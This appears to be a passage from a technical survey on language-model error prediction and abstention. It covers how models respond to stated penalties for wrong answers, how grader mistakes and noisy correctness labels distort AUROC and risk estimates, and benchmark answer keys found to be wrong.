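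The two approaches can also be combined. Zhang and colleagues fitted a probe to the answers that a TruthRL version of Qwen3-8B gave, and used it to withhold some of them. On Natural Questions and PopQA, this combination sometimes had lower risk at low coverage than a probe on a model trained for accuracy. On TriviaQA, the two were nearly equal. The probe could only reduce coverage, because the TruthRL model had produced no answer to the questions it declined.

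### Whether models respond to a stated penalty

Developers could avoid both training and outside thresholds if a model adjusted its own caution to the penalty for errors stated in the prompt. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, giving models 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% likely to be right. But the models, which included Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5-mini, answered almost every question at every penalty, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark. Telling them to use their confidence to decide made almost no difference.

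Zong and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini responded much more to a reward for saying "I don't know" than to a larger penalty for errors. After each "I don't know", they asked the model for its best guess, which showed how many correct answers it had withheld. The table compares the results on PopQA with the threshold that follows from the cost rule.

| Points for right / wrong / "I don't know" | Threshold by the cost rule | Risk | Right answers given, as a share of all right answers |
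|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 0.70 | 41.8% | 90.0% |
| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 0.01 | 44.5% | 94.2% |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 0.99 | 42.5% | 90.6% |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | never answer | 28.5% | 67.7% |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 should have made the model withhold all but its safest answers, but the risk hardly changed. The reward of 40 for abstaining made it much more cautious, but it should have stopped answering altogether. With the reward held at 0.4, introducing a penalty of 1 did lower coverage, from 76.4% to 68.9%.

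Giving a model permission to abstain can have a larger and less predictable effect. When Zong and colleagues told models to say "I don't know" if they were uncertain, coverage fell to 29% for GPT-5 mini and 0.2% for Llama 3 8B, while Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite still answered about 70% of the questions.

Other studies found more sensitivity to penalties for wrong answers. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Wu and colleagues found that frontier models declined more multiple-choice questions as the penalty grew, but not by the amounts that would have maximized their scores. The models chose better when the researchers separated answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score into different steps.

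A model can also use its confidence without adjusting to the penalty. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) treats the chance of abstaining as a function of confidence and question difficulty, and estimates the confidence at which a model is equally likely to answer or abstain. This confidence level works like a built-in threshold, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that for many models it changes very little when the stated penalty changes.

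Wang and colleagues also applied the cost rule outside the model, using each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models in their main comparison. GPT-5-mini's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.537 to −0.087, and Gemini-3-Flash's rose from −0.517 to −0.169. But all ten scores stayed below zero, so each model would have scored higher by never answering. The cost rule worked poorly because the models' stated confidence was far too high. Gemini-3-Flash, for example, reported an average confidence of 89% and had a calibration error of 0.499.

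## When the labels of right and wrong are unreliable

Developers use correctness labels to train error predictors, test them and choose their thresholds, so mistakes by the grader that produced the labels can go unnoticed. If a grader often wrongly rejects long answers, an error predictor trained on its labels will learn to flag long answers as likely errors, and these predictions will look correct in a test that uses the same grader.

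### How graders make mistakes

| Grader | How it decides | Typical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Looks for the answer on a list of accepted answers | Rejects valid answers that aren't on the list |
| Word overlap (ROUGE, BLEU) | Measures how many words or phrases the answer shares with the reference | Rejects wordy answers, accepts answers with one crucial wrong word |
| Learned similarity (BERTScore, SentenceBERT) | Compares numerical representations of the two texts | Depends heavily on a cutoff that suits one task and not another |
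| Language-model judge | Reads the question, reference and answer, then replies yes or no | Changes its verdict with the model, the prompt or chance |
| Exact checker | Runs tests or compares values | Rejects unusual notation, accepts right results with bad reasoning |
| People | Read the answer and apply their own knowledge | Disagree, miss errors and write faulty references |

ROUGE-L, a common overlap measure, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Its F1 version combines precision and recall. If the reference is "Richard Nixon", the answer "The pardon on that date went to Richard Nixon" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 2/9, so its F1 is 0.36. Several papers on uncertainty use a cutoff of 0.5, so this answer would count as wrong. With the same cutoff, "December 15, 2021" would count as correct when the right date is December 15, 2022, because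 two of the three words match. Using recall alone removes the penalty for length, but then "Gerald Ford or Richard Nixon" also scores 1.

Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, found a simpler problem in widely used software. ROUGE-2 compares pairs of words, and the standard code returns zero if either the model's answer or the reference answer has fewer than two words. BLEU compares runs of up to four words, and its standard code returns zero if either answer has fewer than four. Most reference answers in the question-answering datasets they studied have only one or two words, so the code often gives a perfect answer a score of zero.

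A judge can also fail because the reference answer is wrong. Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most, and most had obvious labelling problems. One asks which Canadian-born actor played an Irishman in *The Eagle Has Landed*, but the accepted answers are names for the Scottish county of Sutherland rather than the actor. Another asks what kodkods, margays, oncillas and caracals are, and its only accepted answer is "(Wild) at", apparently a damaged copy of "wild cat".

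### Valid answers among the confident errors

Kamath and colleagues checked how often exact match had wrongly marked answers as errors. In each of two settings, they inspected 100 of their error predictor's 1,000 most confident errors. With TriviaQA as the unknown domain and NewsQA as the known one, 62% of these "errors" were valid alternative answers or differed from the reference only in where the selected text began or ended. With HotpotQA as the unknown domain, the share was 34%. These percentages apply only to the most confident errors, which affect AURC most.

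Labels of "right" can also be misleading. Kamath and colleagues inspected right answers that the system had withheld. In 25% of the TriviaQA cases, the passage didn't contain enough evidence for the answer. In 65% of the HotpotQA cases, the passage contained only one plausible answer, so the base model may have guessed it. A low confidence score was reasonable in these cases, but the test counted it as a mistake.

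The grading method also affected calibration. MaxProb seemed underconfident on SQuAD, where the test set lists several accepted answers per question but the training data contain only one. When Kamath and colleagues accepted only one answer per question in grading SQuAD, MaxProb was well calibrated.

### Random label errors

Suppose a grader gives the wrong label to a random share p of the answers. Ielanskyi and colleagues derive the effect on AUROC, the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one:

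measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

With 10% of the labels flipped, a true AUROC of 0.90 would be measured as 0.82. But the formula behind this estimate holds only when right and wrong answers are equally common, a "class balance assumption" stated in the paper's appendix. In the paper's SQuAD experiments, the models answered 74% to 96% of the questions correctly.

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private AUC Computation in Vertical Federated Learning*, use a more general formula that they credit to earlier work. They flip labels on purpose to protect private data, then correct the result. With α as the share of answers labelled right that are actually wrong, and β as the share of answers labelled wrong that are actually right, the formula is

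measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − α − β) + (α + β)/2

The formula comes from comparing one answer labelled right with one labelled wrong, each picked at random. If both labels are correct, the chance that the score puts the answers in the labelled order is the true AUROC. If both labels are flipped, the chance is 1 minus the true AUROC. If only one is flipped, the answers are either both right or both wrong, so the chance is 0.5. The formula is the average of these chances, weighted by how often each case occurs.

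When right and wrong answers are equally common, α and β both equal p, which gives Ielanskyi and colleagues' version. For a more accurate model, β is much larger. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, flipping 10% of the labels moves 90 right answers into the "wrong" group and 10 wrong answers out of it, leaving 90 of each in the group. The table shows how flipping 10% of the labels affects a confidence score with a true AUROC of 0.90.

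| Base model's accuracy | Share of answers labelled wrong that are right | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 80% | 31% | 0.77 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.70 |
| 95% | 68% | 0.63 |
| 98% | 84% | 0.56 |

The same rate of label errors therefore lowers the measured AUROC more as base models improve. A researcher who compared these models might conclude that errors become harder to predict, although the true AUROC is 0.90 in every row. At 90% accuracy, even a perfect confidence score would have a measured AUROC of only 0.74.

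Grading mistakes lower an error predictor's measured AUROC mostly when the grader rejects right answers. If the model is right 90% of the time, a grader that rejects 10% of the right answers and makes no other mistakes lowers the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.71. A grader that only makes the opposite mistake, accepting 10% of the wrong answers, lowers it by less than 0.01.

When choosing a threshold, it is more dangerous for the grader to mark wrong answers as correct than the reverse. Suppose a system's true risk is 6%, but the grader accepts a third of the wrong answers. The measured risk is then 4%, so the system could appear to meet a 5% limit that it exceeds. Random flips in both directions usually raise the measured risk. If 10% of the labels are flipped, a true risk of 2% is measured as 11.6%, and no threshold could meet a 5% target even if the system made no errors.

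Developers can in principle recover the true AUROC by reversing the formula, but they first have to estimate the grader's flip rate by checking some labels by hand. Sun and colleagues, who make the same correction, know the flip rate because they chose it. Small errors in the estimate change the result considerably. In the 90% example, assuming a flip rate of 8% instead of 10% gives a corrected AUROC of 0.83, and assuming 12% gives 1.02, which is impossible. Estimating the rate to within two percentage points requires checking roughly 860 answers by hand.

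Random errors do less harm in training. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) cites a 2015 proof that the scoring rule with the best AUROC on randomly corrupted labels is also the best on clean ones. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) extends the result beyond uniform flips. It also discusses a model in which borderline examples get wrong labels more often, which seems reasonable for human annotators. These results concern the best possible ranking, which a developer with few labels may not find.

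Incorrect labels harm calibration more. With 10% of the labels flipped, an answer that is certain to be right still has a 10% chance of being labeled "wrong". An error predictor that fits these labels perfectly never gives a score above 0.9, so a threshold of 0.95 would withhold every answer.

### Label errors that favor one method

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, distinguish label errors that are unrelated to the confidence score from errors that are correlated with it. They call AUROC "unbiased" when the errors are unrelated to the score. This is true for comparing methods on the same data, because no method gains an advantage, but the AUROC values still move toward 0.5. Correlated errors can change which method ranks best.

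Suppose a model gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and half of each group are long. A score that prefers short answers has an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. Now suppose the grader mislabels half of the long right answers as wrong. The answers labelled right are then 40 short and 20 long, while those labelled wrong are 10 short and 30 long. The same useless score now has a measured AUROC of 0.71.

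Santilli and colleagues tested for this effect with seven graders, four datasets, four base models and eight uncertainty methods. Changing only the grader changed the ranking of the methods. Perplexity, probes and the probability of the whole answer moved the most. The probability of the whole answer and the F1 version of ROUGE-L share a bias toward short answers.

The researchers also tested answer length as an uncertainty score. It was competitive when they graded answers by word overlap or learned similarity, but came last when language-model judges graded them.

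Four people labelled each of 450 answers to test which graders could be trusted. Language-model judges and AlignScore matched the human labels best, followed by the recall version of ROUGE-L with a cutoff that requires every word of the reference to appear in the answer in order. Some of the other graders showed no agreement with the human labels because their cutoffs were badly chosen, and the best cutoff differed between datasets.

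However, answer length can be a real signal of error. When Ielanskyi and colleagues used several judges as graders, length was among the three best methods in 31% of their question-answering tests, compared with 12.5% for basic semantic entropy. Long answers may really be wrong more often on some datasets, so researchers can't assume that a length-based score succeeds only because of the grader.

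Ielanskyi and colleagues also measured how much a researcher could gain by choosing a convenient grader. For each of 14 methods, they picked the grader and settings that made it look best. The table shows how often some of these methods reached the top three.

| Confidence score | Average over judges | Most favorable grader |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token log-probability | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
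| Probability of the model's top answer | 37.5% | 68.8% |
| Answer length | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| P(True) | 25.0% | 37.5% |

Thirteen of the 14 methods gained. A researcher can get the same benefit without cheating, by trying a few reasonable graders and reporting the clearest result. Choosing the grader before seeing any results would prevent this.

Language-model judges can also be biased. Santilli and colleagues warn that if the same model grades the answers and is part of the uncertainty method, its errors in the two roles may be correlated and make the method look better than it is. They also suggest that writing style might affect both a judge's grades and a model's stated confidence. They recommend checking any judge against human labels before using it on a new task.

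### Averaging over several judges

Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend using several judges with different models and prompts. They calculate a method's AUROC separately with each judge's labels, then average the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of a method's AUROC reached 0.04, which gives a 95% interval of roughly ±0.08, as large as many of the differences between published methods. Using four judges halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. Grading all their experiments cost only about $40 because the replies are just a few words long.

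Averaging the AUROCs measured with different judges reduces the influence of any one judge's biases, but random label errors still move the result toward 0.5. If every judge flips 10% of the labels at random and the base model is 90% accurate, each measured AUROC is about 0.70 and so is the average. Taking a majority vote on each label before computing the AUROC would work better in that case. With three judges whose mistakes are independent, only 2.8% of the labels would be wrong, and the measured AUROC would rise to 0.82.

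Real judges' mistakes aren't fully independent. All the judges see the same reference answer, so a wrong reference can mislead them all, and then averaging or voting won't correct the error. Disagreement between judges still helps find bad questions, as the inspection of TriviaQA showed, but it can't reveal mistakes they all share.

### Tests that avoid approximate labels

On some tasks, a program can check an answer without comparing it to a reference text. Ielanskyi and colleagues used two such benchmarks: BigCodeBench, where unit tests check the model's code, and COLLIE, where the model must write text that meets given constraints. Many texts can meet the same constraints, so judge models prompted to decide whether an answer meant the same as the reference did badly on COLLIE. Only the largest judge models, when prompted to decide whether the answer was correct, ranked the uncertainty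 methods similarly to the exact checker.

Checking answers exactly avoids noisy labels but makes the test narrower. Success on code doesn't show that a method can detect a false date in a biography, and the best methods differed between tasks. EigenScore, which measures how much the internal representations of several answers vary, was among the methods that did well on code.

Other tests don't need correctness labels because the researcher controls which inputs should produce more uncertainty. One test mixes ordinary questions with questions that are unanswerable or have no settled answer, and checks whether uncertainty is higher on the second kind. Another shuffles some of the words in a passage and checks whether uncertainty rises as more words are shuffled.

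These tests measure whether a score responds to strange input, which does not always make an answer wrong. Kamath and colleagues' base model, for example, got many unfamiliar questions right. A model can also answer correctly after part of the passage has been shuffled, and its uncertainty should then stay low.

Ielanskyi and colleagues found that dividing a score by answer length lowered performance in almost every test but helped in the one with shuffled passages. A developer who chose a method by that test alone could pick one that is worse at predicting errors. Such tests are useful as an additional check on a method that already does well on labelled answers.

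### When the model is right and the answer key is wrong

Grading becomes harder when the base model is as good as the experts who wrote the reference answers. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished physics problems for *TheoPhysEval*. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. They graded numerical answers because they expected a language-model judge to make mistakes when comparing formulas. With web access, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50.

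The researchers initially marked several more of the model's answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions, and the model's answer was right in every one of these cases. Since the model had only one real failure, even three such mistakes in the answer key would mean that three of the four answers labelled wrong were right, making the labels useless for training or testing an error predictor.

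In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review 308 apparent errors on six physics benchmarks, most of them in GPT-5.6-Sol's answers. The table shows what caused these apparent errors.

| Benchmark | Faulty question or reference | Grader's mistake | Model's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
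| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 |
| Total | 194 | 95 | 19 |

Only 6% of the apparent errors were clearly the model's. PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which both use rule-based checkers, had the most grading mistakes. In one case, the checker gave the model zero credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6), although this equals the reference answer, √6P/18. An error predictor trained on such labels could learn to detect unusual notation or badly written questions while learning little about physics mistakes.

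The 6% figure doesn't apply to wrong labels in general, because for the first four benchmarks the physicists reviewed only questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt by a very strong model. Faulty references are most likely among those questions. The physicists didn't check these benchmarks for wrong answers that the grader had accepted. A faulty question also doesn't mean the model was right, since an ambiguous question may have no single right answer.

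Some errors that remained after the corrections would be hard for an error predictor to catch. In one problem, all four of the model's attempts found the right three numbers, 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals instead of the numbers. The attempts agreed, so semantic entropy would be zero.

A checker that grades only the final answer can label a response right even when its reasoning is flawed. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) tested 39 models on 75 problems in quantum field theory. The best models exceeded 95% accuracy, but models sometimes reached correct answers through reasoning that didn't support them. Labels for the final answer may be enough for a user who only needs a number, but a user who plans to build on the derivation also needs labels for the reasoning.

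### Training with few or weak labels

Careful human labels are expensive, so researchers often combine a small number of them with cheaper labels. Lee and colleagues do this while still limiting the risk of a system that can withhold answers. People label some answers by *entailment*, which means checking whether the reference follows from the model's answer. A language model trained on entailment then labels the rest. The human labels show how often these automatic labels are wrong:

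true risk = share labelled wrong automatically + wrong answers it missed − right answers it rejected

All three terms are shares of the answers given. If the automatic labels mark 12% of the answers as wrong, including 3% that are actually right, and miss another 4% that are wrong, the true risk is 12% − 3% + 4% = 13%. The method replaces each term with a statistical bound, so the total is unlikely to understate the risk.

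Lee and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions with a target risk of 25%. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the method answered 73.3% of the questions using 75% of the human labels and 10,000 questions without human labels. The version that relied only on human labels used all of them and answered 75.4%. For the smaller Alpaca-7B, the method answered 31.7% and the version with only human labels answered 29.6%. The method saved a quarter of the human labels, which is a modest reduction.

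The same experiments show that a strict grader can make the procedure too cautious. With exact match, the procedure couldn't guarantee a risk below 25% for either model, although the actual risk for GPT-3.5-Turbo was only 9% to 13%. It also withheld Alpaca's correct answer that Tom Felton plays Draco Malfoy, because the reference used the actor's full name, Thomas Andrew Felton. Entailment accepts this answer, but it can also accept answers that contain false details. For example, "Richard Nixon, who died in 1980, received the pardon" entails the right answer, although Nixon died in 1994.

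Other methods use no human labels of the base model's answers:

- *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) describes a probe for LLaMA-2-7B that learns from a combination of string matching, semantic similarity and a language-model judge. These graders are needed only during training.
- *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) uses labels that Claude 4 Sonnet produced by searching the web, like those of Obeso and colleagues.
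- *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) discusses probes that Kossen and colleagues trained to predict semantic entropy, which requires no judgment of right and wrong.

Each of these probes can inherit the weaknesses of its training labels. A probe that perfectly predicted semantic entropy would remove the need to sample several answers, but it would still miss mistakes that the base model makes consistently.

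Even with ordinary correctness labels, a probe can learn to separate right answers from wrong ones without detecting whether they are true. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) notes that right and wrong answers often differ in length and phrasing, and that benchmarks contain other accidental patterns a probe can use. The study found a correctness signal that transfers to new data, but reading it reliably required both removing such patterns from the labels and using small non-linear probes. These probes beat linear ones by 0.05 to 0.10 AUROC on familiar data and led in five of six tests on unfamiliar data.

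Developers who train on cheap labels can look for these problems by testing the error predictor on a smaller set of answers that people have checked carefully. If it predicts the original grader's labels much better than the people's, it has probably learned some of the grader's mistakes. The sample should include both answers the grader accepted and answers it rejected, because reviewing only the rejected ones would miss errors the grader let through.
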